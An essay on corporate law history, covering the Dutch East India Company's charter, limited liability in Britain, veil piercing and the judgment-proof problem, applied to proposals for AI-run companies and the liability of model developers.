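Partitioning also saves creditors work. Hansmann and colleagues imagine a medieval merchant with a cloth business in Florence, a trading firm in Bruges and a bank in Rome. Entity shielding lets a wool supplier in Florence mostly ignore the other two businesses, which it would otherwise have to worry about. The same would be true if Ana owned ten AI-run companies. But if copies of one agent ran all ten, a single fault could ruin them all in the same week. The law would keep their assets apart, but a supplier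 who sold to several of them would be less diversified than it would appear from the company register.

### Capital that owners could not take back

Before 1602, Dutch merchants usually formed a new company for each voyage to Asia and wound it up when the ships came home. *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622–1625* (de Jongh, 2010) reports that 50 of the 65 ships that sailed between 1595 and 1602 returned. The best expedition made a profit of 399%. Investors had no vote, but they could stay out of the next voyage if they disliked how the directors had behaved.

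In 1602 the States General, the federal assembly of the Dutch Republic, pushed the competing firms to merge into the Dutch East India Company. The company's charter gave it a monopoly of Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope for 21 years (Reynders 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). It also required a general audit after ten years, which anyone could attend, and investors could then withdraw their money. Investors put in about 6.4 million guilders.

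*The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) shows how badly this plan fitted the business. The founders expected sales from one fleet to pay for the next, but ships were away for more than three years on average, and by 1609 war was costing over 400,000 guilders a year. The admiral Cornelis Matelieff wanted a permanent base in Asia but saw why nobody would finance one. Existing investors would be paid out in 1612, so they had no reason to fund forts that would pay off later. Nor would new investors have reason to join in 1612 unless the company's position was already secure. Matelieff advised ignoring the payout date, and in July 1612 the States General let the company do so.

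From then on, investors who wanted to leave had to find someone to buy their shares. Hansmann and colleagues date permanent capital to 1623, after the States General had renewed the charter, but by then the company had been keeping investors' money for a decade. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, kept liquidating and raising new capital until 1657. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (Perotti, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, 2016) attributes the Dutch lead in Asian trade, which lasted two centuries, to this difference. Some of that lead must also be due to the Dutch state's support, which the English company could not match at first. Still, it is hard to see how a business that returned everyone's money every few years could have built and kept a chain of trading posts.

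This benefit may be fairly small for AI-run companies. An agent that rents its computing by the hour and sells phone chargers doesn't need to finance long-lived assets like the chartered companies' forts. Locked-in capital would matter more to an agent that ran a power station or spent fifteen years developing a drug, but ordinary corporations can already finance such projects.

### The missing accounts

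The Dutch investors lost their right to withdraw and did not get the audit. Isaac Le Maire, a former director, had petitioned against this in 1609. He had his own interests at stake, since he was planning a rival company and later bet that the share price would fall, but he was right about the charter. De Jongh has no doubt that the directors broke it with the authorities' support.

When no second audit appeared ten years later and the directors asked for a fifty-year extension, investors holding almost 40% of the capital revolted. Their pamphlets suggested that the directors had smeared the account book with bacon and let the dogs eat it. They accused directors of selling the company's silk to one another for a third less than merchants would pay, then reselling it to the same merchants. The charter gave directors 1% of the cost of fitting out each fleet, so they earned more when ships cost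 more. The pamphleteers complained that the ships were far too large.

On paper, the investors won most of the argument. The charter of 1623 promised an audit "with open doors and windows", restricted directors' dealings with the company, ended their commission on costs and set up a committee of nine large investors to supervise them. City magistrates had to approve directors' sales to the company, but many directors were themselves city magistrates. In 1624 the Amsterdam directors took the books away from the auditors and declared the matter closed. The States General had been pressing the directors to cooperate, but stopped in 1625 because it needed the company's help in disputes with England and France.

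The state wrote the controls and then waived them because it had an interest in the company, which is more surprising than the directors' greed. Delaware relies on company fees, so it might find it similarly awkward to close a successful AI-run company.

### From charters to registration

The English company began as a private venture of London merchants. Its members elected the directors every year and could dismiss them, a power that the Dutch investors envied. Its first charter ran for fifteen years, but the Crown could end it sooner with two years' notice if the trade did not benefit the realm.

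Other English businesses wanted charters too, but Parliament issued only ten between 1630 and 1680, according to Hansmann and colleagues. One reason was that established companies lobbied against new competitors. Hansmann and colleagues also see a concern for creditors, since charters went mostly to businesses such as canals, whose assets the people in charge could not easily carry off, while manufacturers usually got none. Medieval investors had likewise been willing to leave their money in a trading voyage because the goods were in the hull of a ship, where neither partner could quietly remove them. An AI-run company's assets may be mostly money and data, which the agent can send anywhere in seconds, so such a company is the kind of business Parliament would have been least inclined to charter.

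Merchants who could not get charters formed large partnerships, had trustees hold the property and sold shares. The Bubble Act of 1720 banned unchartered companies from selling shares, and chartered ones from entering businesses that their charters did not cover. Hansmann and colleagues found only one attempt to enforce the act in the eighteenth century. More than a thousand unchartered companies eventually operated in England, some with thousands of shareholders, and Parliament repealed the act in 1825. Supporters of the Delaware draft could fairly cite this as evidence that banning a useful form of business does not eliminate it. It also shows that businesses can grow large under an uncertain legal status, which weakens the claim that AI agents urgently need a new legal status.

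In 1811 New York passed a general incorporation law that let five or more people form a company in certain branches of manufacturing by filing a certificate, without asking the legislature for a charter. The company could have at most $100,000 of capital and could last twenty years. Britain followed in 1844 with a law that let businesses incorporate by registering, and required partnerships with more than 25 members or with transferable shares to do so. Registered companies had to follow uniform disclosure rules and could not reduce their capital until they had paid off any creditors who objected.

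Once people could form a company by registering it, officials no longer had the discretion to refuse. The other controls faded more slowly, and later law replaced them with rules that apply to all companies or to particular industries.

| Control | Under a charter | After general incorporation | Main replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A particular trade or project | Founders drafted purposes ever more broadly; Delaware now accepts "any lawful" business | Directors' duties; licences for industries such as banking |
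| Fixed term | 21 years for the Dutch company, 15 for the English | Twenty years in New York in 1811; now usually unlimited | Insolvency law, which closes companies that cannot pay |
| Revocation | The Crown could end the English charter on notice | Registrars strike off companies that stop filing or paying fees; courts seldom dissolve one for misconduct | Fines, lawsuits and prosecution of managers |
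| Public accounts | A public audit every ten years for the Dutch company | Compulsory in Britain in 1844, optional from 1856, with audits compulsory again from 1900 | Disclosure rules, strictest for companies with publicly traded shares |

Most of the controls that replaced those on chartered companies work after something has gone wrong, and several depend on having a human manager to sue or prosecute. Replacing the older controls with these was reasonable when every company had a human manager.

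Some legal scholars think human managers matter less to a corporation than they seem to. Watson (2021) argues that the corporation has been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century. From 1657 the English company's board had to serve the company's permanent fund of capital instead of following shareholders' instructions, and a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) concludes that control by AI is therefore less radical than it appears. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, objects that people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. Watson's history explains whom a board serves, and software could in principle serve a fund of capital as well as a merchant could. But the board of 1657 consisted of people whom members could question, dismiss and take to court, and the history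 gives no reason to think the arrangement would have worked without these controls.

### The Dutch company as a precedent

President Milei chose the Dutch company as the model for his bill. According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), he compared non-human corporations with the invention of the limited liability company in 1602 in his *Financial Times* article of 3 June 2026. He wrote: "Let Buenos Aires be for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail."

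Harari replied that people felt the consequences more elsewhere than in Amsterdam. Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood* gives his example, Jayakarta, the port on Java that is now Jakarta. The company captured it in 1619. Two years later its governor-general, Jan Pietersz Coen, set out to seize the Banda Islands, which supplied Europe's nutmeg. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) describes how the company slaughtered the islanders, who had resisted its demand that they trade with nobody else.

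Milei answered, in the statement from the Office of the President of Argentina, that the company had sovereign powers and so "it was the State that caused and allowed the abuse". An AI-run company would have no army, and the law could dissolve it or seize its assets.

The charter supports Milei's account of the company's powers. It let the company make treaties, build forts, keep soldiers and appoint judges, all in the name of the States General. *The Rise of the Company-State* describes the company as part business and part state, and contrasts it with the English company, whose charter of 1600 gave it no explicit power to wage war. In 1622, some of the rebellious shareholders proposed that the States General should fight the wars and maintain the forts, and leave the merchants to trade, which would have made the company much less dangerous.

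But the state did not supply the motive or most of the money. Gelderblom and colleagues report that Coen first wanted the States General to send the forces, but the company's board rejected his plan. The board then decided to buy all the spices it could, to keep the English from undercutting its prices, and hoped the extra sales would pay for Coen's conquests. Locked-in capital, the corporate feature that economists most admire in the company, arose because forts and warships needed long-term finance. According to de Jongh, shareholders stopped protesting mainly because the company prospered, first of all from its new monopoly of nutmeg and mace. The English company started without sovereign powers, but it obtained the right to make war in Asia in 1661 and went on to rule much of India. A company may therefore acquire such powers once it is rich and useful enough.

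The Dutch company's history also weakens Milei's reassurance that the law can dissolve an AI-run company or hold it liable. The Dutch company had a charter with an expiry date, a compulsory audit and a right of withdrawal, but the state set aside all three when they became inconvenient.

Harari's analogy is also imperfect, since nothing in Argentina's bill resembles a power to conquer islands, and most companies since 1602 have done business without killing anyone. But his warning still applies to harm done far from where a company is registered. The people of Banda had no shares, no vote in Holland and no court that would hear them. A company registered in Buenos Aires whose software does business worldwide could also do most of its harm to people whom Argentine politicians have little reason to protect. This would be true of a company with a human manager as well, but that manager could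 be arrested where they live.

The Dutch East India Company was chartered in 1602, but its corporate form took about twenty years to develop. Its capital became permanent in 1612, and its directors were personally liable for its debts until 1623. Before then they borrowed on their own account, and in 1611 officials in Zeeland threatened to imprison them because the company had not paid its import duties. This personal liability is an odd precedent for a company run by software, which cannot be imprisoned.

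### Which charter controls would still work

An AI-run company could easily operate under a stated purpose. It might even keep to it better than people do, if the owner or the bank blocked payments for anything else. The purpose would have to be narrow, though, because no one can enforce a limit as broad as "any lawful business".

Public accounts should be even easier to produce. The Dutch directors said an annual audit was impractical with ships in thirty places across Asia, but software can record every payment as it makes it. The Dutch accounts became an issue only because angry investors kept asking for them. Ana, as the sole owner of a profitable company, may prefer not to look too closely, and a company without an owner has no investors who could ask. Someone else would need the right to inspect the accounts and a reason to do so.

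The Delaware draft sets a fixed term for its whole experiment, but a term would constrain a company like Ana's less than it did the Dutch company. The Dutch term of 21 years was much of a merchant's career, and starting again would have meant winning over more than a thousand subscribers in Amsterdam alone. Ana could register a successor on the day her company expired and install the same agent, with the same suppliers and customers. Her business would continue, and the expiry might even help her leave old claims behind. Revocation has the same problem. Losing a charter was a disaster when Parliament granted one every five years, but a new registration costs little. To have a similar effect today, an expiry or a revocation would have to keep applying to the owner and the software in the next company.

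Other terms of the Dutch charter make sense only for people. Directors swore on their honour to keep honest accounts, and new ones had to invest at least 1,000 Flemish pounds of their own money, or half that in two of the smaller ports. An AI agent can recite an oath but has no honour to lose, and any money it staked would be someone else's. The charter set no term for directors and relied on deaths and departures to reduce the number of directors from more than seventy to sixty. An agent does not die or retire, so a bad one stays until somebody removes it.

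The registration laws set thresholds based on the number of people involved. New York required at least five founders, and Britain's 1844 act applied to partnerships with more than 25 members. Legislators reasonably assumed that a business big enough to do serious damage would need many people. With AI agents, one person can run a business of that size. A legislature that wanted the same effect now would have to use another measure, such as turnover or the number of people the company could harm.

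## Limited liability and the conditions attached to it

If Ana's company fails with $100,000 in assets and $500,000 in debts, limited liability means its creditors lose $400,000 and she loses only what she invested.

### What investors gain and who pays for it

If a thousand people owned a railway in equal shares and each was liable for all of its debts, creditors would pursue the richest shareholders first. A rich shareholder would therefore need to know how wealthy the others were and whether they were selling their shares to poorer people. She would also have to watch the managers closely. If she bought shares in a second railway, her whole fortune would be exposed to that railway's debts as well.

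In the standard economic account, which *The Introduction of Limited Liability into the English and Australian Colonial Companies* (Lipton, 2018) summarizes, limited liability lets investors leave management to others and spread their money over many companies. It also makes a share worth the same to everyone, because its value does not depend on how rich the other shareholders are.

Much of this argument assumes that the alternative to limited liability is to make each shareholder liable for everything the company cannot pay. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), give the example of a hotel company that is left with $200 million of damages it cannot pay after a fire. If each shareholder were liable for the full amount, a rich investor with 5% of the shares would owe $200 million. Under "pro rata" liability, where shareholders pay in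 proportion to their holdings, the same investor would owe $10 million, even if the other shareholders could not pay.

Creditors bear the losses that limited liability spares the owners. A bank can look at the company's accounts, charge more interest or refuse to lend. It can also ask Ana for a personal guarantee, which removes her protection for that loan. The tenant whose flat burned down could do none of this. Lawyers call the bank a voluntary creditor and the tenant an involuntary one, meaning someone owed money by a company they never chose to deal with. Hansmann and Kraakman would classify creditors by whether they could have judged the risk beforehand and declined it. By that test, even the visitor who bought the charger might be an involuntary creditor, since a buyer can't see a wiring fault.

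Companies structure themselves with this gap in mind. James Hardie, once Australia's largest asbestos manufacturer, reorganized partly to separate its main building products business from present and future claims by people with asbestos diseases. According to Lipton, a 2004 public inquiry found significant deficiencies in the law on harms that take years to appear.

### Britain adopts the rule

When a British company registered under the 1844 act failed, its creditors could still pursue every member for its debts, as a speaker reminded the House of Lords (Hansard). Limited liability usually required a charter. Lipton reports that the Board of Trade, the department responsible, granted 97 of the 163 applications it received between 1837 and 1855. The charter for one workmen's housing scheme cost over £1,000.

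The campaign for limited liability began with middle-class reformers who called themselves Christian Socialists. After the revolutions of 1848, they hoped workers would be less hostile to employers whose businesses they could safely invest in. Most manufacturers opposed the reform because they already had enough capital and did not want new competitors. The economist John Ramsay McCulloch thought Parliament could hardly devise a better scheme for encouraging "speculation, overtrading, and swindling". Lord Curriehill objected that people are morally obliged to pay their debts and compensate those they wrong.

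In 1854 a royal commission voted five to three against extending limited liability and found no evidence that industry was short of capital. But a memorandum to the commission reported that 20 English companies had incorporated in France in 1853 and 1854, and a minister used it to argue that businesses were going abroad for limited liability. Delaware's officials make a similar argument about AI agents today.

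Parliament ignored the commission within about a year. Most of the debate had been about partnerships that would protect only passive investors and leave managing partners fully liable, but the government instead rushed through a bill for companies. The Lords added a minimum of 25 shareholders, which one MP considered fatal to a chief object of the bill, according to Hansard's *Limited Liability Bill* (11 August 1855). Another MP thought it better to accept the amendment than to risk losing the bill, and it became law. Under the Limited Liability Act 1855, the 25 together had to hold three-quarters of the capital and pay up 20% of it at the start.

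These conditions lasted less than a year. In a speech of 1 February 1856, printed in Hansard, the minister Robert Lowe told the Commons that such rules burdened honest companies and barely inconvenienced dishonest ones. He said promoters had bought signatures for a shilling or a pint of beer under the 1844 act, and two of them could simply declare the capital paid. Idle cash tempted directors to steal, and official registration even made frauds look respectable. Lowe said limited liability was "if anything" a right, because people should be free to make whatever contracts they liked.

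That is a good argument about banks and suppliers, but it does not apply to accident victims, who made no contract. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that lawmakers paid little attention to the difference because accidents large enough to bankrupt a big company were then rare.

Lords Overstone and Monteagle entered a formal protest against the new bill (Hansard, 16 June 1856). They complained that every other country with limited liability had attached safeguards to it. They also pointed out that the high profits of a risky trade are partly a premium for the risk, which a prudent trader saves for bad years. The bill would let owners take that money out and leave their creditors with the losses in bad years.

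The act passed in July. The text in the Irish Statute Book's *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* lets any seven people form a limited company and sets no minimum capital. A few safeguards remained:

- "Limited" had to be the last word of the company's name, as a warning to creditors.
- Directors who knowingly paid a dividend from an insolvent company became liable for its debts, up to the amount of the dividend.
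- If membership fell below seven for more than six months, each remaining member who carried on was liable for all the debts the company then took on.
- A court could close a company that had lost three-quarters of its capital.

Creditors kept some claim on a company's owners for a time after Parliament stopped requiring it. Lipton describes how companies commonly issued shares with a high face value and collected only part of it, so shareholders owed the rest if the company failed.

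Lowe would not go as far as allowing a company with one member. He predicted that creditors would always say the trader had acted personally and the trader would always say the company had acted, creating opportunities for "vexation, quibbling, and perjury".

The case of Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, soon showed that this refusal had little effect. He sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 shares and his wife and five children held one each. That made seven members, the minimum still required by the *Companies Act, 1862* (Irish Statute Book). The company also owed him £10,000, secured on its assets. When it failed, the lower courts held him responsible for its debts, but in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. The statute required seven members but did not require them to be independent of one another or to own much. Salomon's secured claim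 came before those of the ordinary creditors, who received nothing.

Many countries now let one person form a company with no other shareholders. Ana's company is therefore the kind Lowe wanted to exclude, and he did not intend his reasons for attaching so few conditions to limited liability to apply to it.

### Did limited liability matter as much as its admirers say?

Economic historians often treat limited liability as essential to industrial growth, but its effect is difficult to test because companies usually choose their own legal form, and those with limited liability may differ from the others in many ways. California offers a better test because the state changed the rule for all its companies. Shareholders there were liable pro rata for company debts from 1849, and the state moved to limited liability in stages between 1929 and 1931.

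If investors had disliked being liable, California share prices should have risen when the liability ended. Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, found no evidence of such a rise. In *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers*, Weinstein (2005) asked who had wanted the reform.

The result counts against the claim that stock markets need limited liability, but the crash of those years could easily have hidden a small effect. The result also concerns pro rata liability, which should deter investors much less than liability for all of a company's debts.

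*Don't Buy Shares without It* (Weinstein 2008) reports that American Express had unlimited liability until 1965 and seems to have been the last publicly traded American firm with it. Its shares traded actively. The working paper *Don’t Leave Home Without It* reports that claims against the firm at one point exceeded the market value of its shares. American Express eventually settled the claims at an after-tax cost of $32 million.

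More recent evidence from Canada points the other way. Provinces there passed laws giving limited liability to investors in income trusts, a type of publicly traded business. Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2021) studied 70 trusts in industries from restaurants to oil and gas (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). They found that after the laws passed, the trusts attracted more institutional investors, raised more outside money, invested more and became more profitable. The trusts' market value rose around the time of the legal changes. They also became riskier, and the effects were stronger for energy trusts, which needed more capital and potentially faced larger claims.

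Limited liability probably helps some businesses raise money, especially from institutions with a lot to lose. But owners also gain when it moves losses onto other people, so a higher share price cannot show whether society is better off. Neither the Californian nor the Canadian findings measure what happened to accident victims.

### Ways around the shield

Courts sometimes set aside limited liability and make owners pay a company's debts, a practice lawyers call veil piercing. The tests vary, but American courts usually require proof that the owner ran the company as an extension of himself and that protecting him would permit fraud or serious injustice. Evidence includes mixing personal and company money, ignoring formalities such as separate records, and giving the company far too little capital. Hansmann and Kraakman call the doctrine vague and "largely unprincipled".

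It is hard to hold a shareholder personally liable solely because the company had too little capital. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the facts alleged, because the law allowed him to organize his business that way.

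An AI agent could make veil piercing even harder. It can keep perfect minutes and separate accounts for ten companies at almost no cost, so the untidiness that often reveals a sham would disappear without the companies becoming any safer. Chinese law gives claimants an advantage here. A one-person company's sole shareholder must prove that company and personal assets are separate, according to Junhai Liu's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026). Liu argues that courts should apply this rule to one-person companies that rely on AI and demand records of their money, their algorithms and who authorized what. But good records would also help Ana prove separation, so the rule would mostly catch owners who took money out carelessly.

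The law also limits what owners can take out of a company. Creditors can ask a court to reverse transfers that an insolvent company made for too little in return. In insolvency proceedings, someone other than the owner takes charge of the assets and pays creditors in a fixed order. In the United States, secured lenders are paid first, and accident victims share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. A company that borrows heavily against its inventory may therefore have nothing left for the people it injures.

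A business can survive the insolvency of the company that runs it. Lipton describes "phoenix" companies, whose owners let one company fail, buy its business cheaply through a new one and carry on without the old debts. Ana could do this as easily as she could replace a company whose term had expired.

Limited liability does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs. A taxi driver who runs someone over is personally liable even if the taxi belongs to a company, including one the driver owns. The victim can sue the driver and the company together. The driver may have little money, but the prospect of being sued gives the driver some reason to be careful, regardless of the company's assets.

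### The case for unlimited liability

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their shares, any accident damages that their company cannot. The proposal distinguishes involuntary creditors, such as accident victims, from voluntary ones, such as lenders and suppliers, who would still have no claim on the owners unless they had bargained for one. A business that can leave part of its accident costs to strangers has less reason to spend money on safety, and it may be profitable for its owner even when it does more harm than good. Hansmann and Kraakman see no reason to assume that a business should exist if it could not survive paying for the harm it does.

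They calculate that ordinary investors could bear this. Suppose someone has $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in a company that causes a disaster, and the unpaid damages are five times what the company was worth. Under the pro rata rule the investor would owe $25,000, which is painful but comparable to a bad year on the stock market. To prevent shareholders from selling to people who couldn't pay once a disaster became known, liability would stay with whoever held the shares when managers first realized that claims were very likely or when victims filed them, whichever came first.

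The American hazardous waste industry provides a rough test of attaching conditions to limited liability. In the 1970s, most firms in the industry were small and had hardly any capital. A 1976 law required assets or insurance, and a 1980 law extended liability to owners and operators of waste sites, which courts sometimes took to include parent companies, customers and lenders. Afterwards, the industry had fewer firms, and they were larger and better funded. Because the two laws came close together, it is impossible to say how much of the change liability alone caused.

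The main replies concern enforcement. Joseph Grundfest argued that risky shares would end up with investors beyond the reach of American courts, particularly abroad, and Janet Cooper Alexander argued that individual states lacked the jurisdiction to make the rule work. Hansmann and Kraakman responded in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* (1992). They suggested that companies in dangerous industries might have to keep about 60% of their shares with holders whom American courts could reach, unless they bought a great deal of insurance. They conceded that foreign shareholders were the hardest problem, but fairly observed that neither critic had defended limited liability for accidents as a good rule in itself.

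Other defenders doubt that the problem is large, since few victims of large companies seem to go unpaid. But many unpaid victims may not appear in court records. If a company with only $3 billion does $10 billion of harm to a victim, the victim may settle for $2.5 billion, knowing how little the company has, and the company avoids bankruptcy.

Some scholars would change who is liable. Glynn's *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* argues for holding top corporate officers responsible for their companies' wrongs. Hansmann and Kraakman had already objected that cautious managers would resign and that companies would pay high salaries to judgment-proof managers, who have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. An AI agent with no property of its own would be the cheapest judgment-proof manager. Cheng's *An Economic Analysis of Limited Shareholder Liability in Contractual Claims*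 (2014) goes further than Hansmann and Kraakman and would make owners of closely held companies liable even to creditors with contracts.

The 1991 proposal seems right in principle but hard to apply to companies with many shareholders around the world. Most of the practical difficulties disappear when a company has one known owner within reach of the courts, as the Delaware draft requires.

### One owner or none

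The investor's case for limited liability is weak for a company like Ana's. She has no fellow shareholders whose wealth she must check, and there is no market in her shares. But she may be as passive as any railway investor if the agent does all the work, and limited liability would let her own several such companies without risking everything she has on each. It would also protect her from losing her house over one bad batch of chargers. Insurance can protect her too, and it also pays the victim. If the owner is another company, as Delaware's sandbox would require, the argument about protecting the owner mostly no longer applies, because a company can usually spread its risks better than a person can.

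Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, gives a different reason for protection. Manufacturers face strict liability for defective products but cannot predict what a learning system will do after they sell it, so they might restrict how much their systems learn, much as unlimited liability once kept companies small. Scherer thought it might eventually make sense to make AI systems separate legal entities, with limited liability for their makers and owners. Progress since 2016 suggests that the older liability rules were less of an obstacle than this implies. It may also be right for liability law to make owners hold back a system when they cannot predict the harm it might do.

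If a company has no owner, limited liability protects no one, and there is no shareholder to pay under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule of unlimited liability. They worried that their rule would encourage companies to sell dangerous businesses to people with few assets. If the law allowed ownerless companies, a seller would not need to find such a person. A legislature that wanted owners to pay for accidents would first have to require every company to have an owner.

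Personal liability for one's own wrongs also protects victims less when software makes the decisions. If a human manager had bought the chargers knowing that they overheated, the tenant could sue that manager as well as the company, but with an AI agent there is no manager to sue. Ana might still be liable for her own carelessness, for example if she ignored complaints about fires or gave the agent reckless instructions, but the less she involves herself in the business, the harder that is to prove. Hansmann and Kraakman suspect that limited liability once mattered less in small companies because the main owners had often taken part in the wrong and were personally liable anyway. An owner who puts an agent in charge could therefore be much better protected in practice under the same limited liability rules.

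## Capital and insurance when companies cost almost nothing to create

A $100 million accident costs the owner of a limited liability company with $10 million in assets no more than a $10 million accident would, so some precautions that everyone else would consider worth paying for are not worth it to the owner. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It affects any company with few assets but gets worse when AI agents let one person run as many companies as they like.

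### What a precaution is worth to a company with few assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled a person who might cause an accident and can make it less likely by taking care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the costs that this person expects to bear as:

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that much care, h is the harm, and y is the person's assets. The last term is the smaller of assets and harm, because nobody can pay more than they have. Society would do best if the person minimized x + p(x) × h instead, and the two formulas differ whenever the assets are smaller than the harm. The model assumes that the person is liable regardless of fault and cares only about average costs, and that victims always find and sue the person.

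The owner buys a single fixed-price precaution only if its price is less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by either the amount of the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.

Suppose an AI-run haulage company sends trucks of lithium batteries through road tunnels, where a single fire would cause $100 million of harm. Inspecting the loads costs $500,000 a year and cuts the yearly risk of a fire from 2% to 1%. An owner liable for all the harm would save an average of $1 million a year (1% of $100 million) and would order the inspections. A company with $10 million can lose no more than that, so the inspections would save it only $100,000 a year and it skips them. They become worth buying once the company has more than $50 million, because 1% of $50 million is $500,000.

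Low assets can also make it profitable to run a business that does more harm than good. Without inspections, the trucks do $2 million of harm a year on average, of which the company expects to pay $200,000. If the company earns $1 million a year before accident costs, its owner can expect to make $800,000 a year, while society as a whole loses $1 million. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

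The problem is smaller if the company is liable only when it was careless. Inspecting then removes its whole 2% risk of liability, so inspections become worthwhile at $25 million. But a court would have to decide how much care is enough when software runs the trucks.

Shavell also points out that fear of prison can make people careful when they have little money to lose. A human manager might order the inspections for that reason even at a company with $10 million. Prison does not deter software, so the assets of an AI-run company matter more.

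### Ten companies instead of one

Now suppose the owner divides the trucks equally among ten companies. Each company has a tenth of the risk of a fire and pays a tenth of the inspection costs, but a fire in any one truck still does $100 million of harm.

| | One company | Each of ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one fire | $100 million | $100 million |
| Yearly risk without inspections | 2% | 0.2% |
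| Yearly risk with inspections | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly cost of inspections | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Assets at which inspections pay | $50 million | $50 million |

Each small company needs as much capital as the single large one did, so the same fleet needs $500 million in total. If the owner has only $50 million and gives each company $5 million, inspections save each company $5,000 a year but cost it $50,000. None of them will inspect, although a single company with slightly more than $50 million would have.

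Splitting has this effect only when a smaller company can still cause an accident of the same size. If each of the ten could do at most $10 million of harm, with the original 2% and 1% risks, each would need $5 million and the total would not change. Splitting is therefore more worrying for trucks, drugs and software connected to other people's systems than for a business whose harm is limited to its own customers' orders.

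In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats personhood for AI systems as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability. Zucca asks when such a grant is compatible with efficient care, the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and harm. Zucca argues that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can split their activity among many thinly funded ones, making capital requirements set for each entity ineffective.

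Zucca finds that even entities "of a few units" keep most of the liability shield, so owners don't need a separate company for each truck. If the fleet had 100 trucks and $50 million and were split into companies of five trucks, each company would hold $2.5 million. Inspections would cost each company $25,000 a year but save it only $1,250.

People could form ten companies before AI agents existed, as the New York taxi owner did. But owners who found the paperwork too much trouble kept more of their assets in one place, where victims could reach them.

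### One fault in a thousand companies

Splitting would matter less if the small companies could pool their risks through insurance. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, about ten companies cause one in a typical year, and total losses are almost always between $4 million and $17 million. A common fund of $20 million would run short less than once in 500 years.

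If all 1,000 companies run on the same model and a fault in it is the only cause of loss, they fail together. Losses still average $10 million a year, but 99 years have none and one year has $1 billion, of which the $20 million fund covers 2%. Even if the fault affected only a tenth of the companies, losses that year would be $100 million.

Zucca's second argument is that a shared defect defeats this kind of risk pooling, and insurers have the same worry. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system on a production line that lets through a whole run of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* (Tom's Hardware) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company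 but not a thousand losses at once from the same upstream failure.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI is dependence on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many companies build on. Most of the other threats resemble risks that insurers already handle, such as professional mistakes and computer intrusions.

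Nobody knows how closely real failures would be linked. Companies give the same model different instructions and tools, so a fault that ruins one company may not affect another. A report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company put the direct losses from a severe AI event at about $100 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. That figure describes a scenario, and the company sells AI insurance, but an insurer that doubts the figure could still decline to cover the risk.

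### Why the model's developer matters most

When many companies share a model, its developer can usually prevent faults most cheaply, because it can correct each one once for everyone. Zucca argues that the developer's incentive to prevent faults therefore matters most, and that developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

Zucca compares the arrangement to securitization, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them and sells claims on the repayments to investors. A bank that sells the whole bundle has little reason to check whether the borrowers can repay, so regulators require it to keep at least 5% of the risk. The developer is in the bank's position because it made the agent whose quality matters. The victims hold the senior claims, which are paid first, but unlike investors they had no chance to set a price for the risk.

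On Zucca's analysis, 5% would be far too little. The developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full harm.

Suppose the 1,000 companies have $100,000 each, or $100 million in total, and a shared failure would do $1 billion of harm, leaving $900 million unpaid. Suppose also that the developer could halve the yearly chance of failure, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $4.8 million a year on testing. The testing would be worth doing because it would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year.

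The companies have $100 million at stake between them, so they would pay up to $500,000 a year more for a model they knew to be safer. Testing costs $4.8 million, and the developer would spend the remaining $4.3 million only to avoid liability. For that to be worthwhile, it must be liable for at least $860 million, or about 96% of the unpaid loss. If customers cannot tell whether the developer did the testing, they will not pay extra for it, and the developer must be liable for at least $960 million. A developer liable for 5% of the unpaid loss would save $225,000 a year by testing.

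Zucca also criticizes capital rules based on a solvency standard. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% standard, which requires enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. Suppose a shared failure would cost $1 billion and has a 0.4% chance of happening each year. Because that chance is below 0.5%, the standard requires no capital against the failure. A company that reduced the chance to 0.1% would prevent an average of $3 million of harm a year, but its capital requirement would stay the same. Zucca concludes that regulators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

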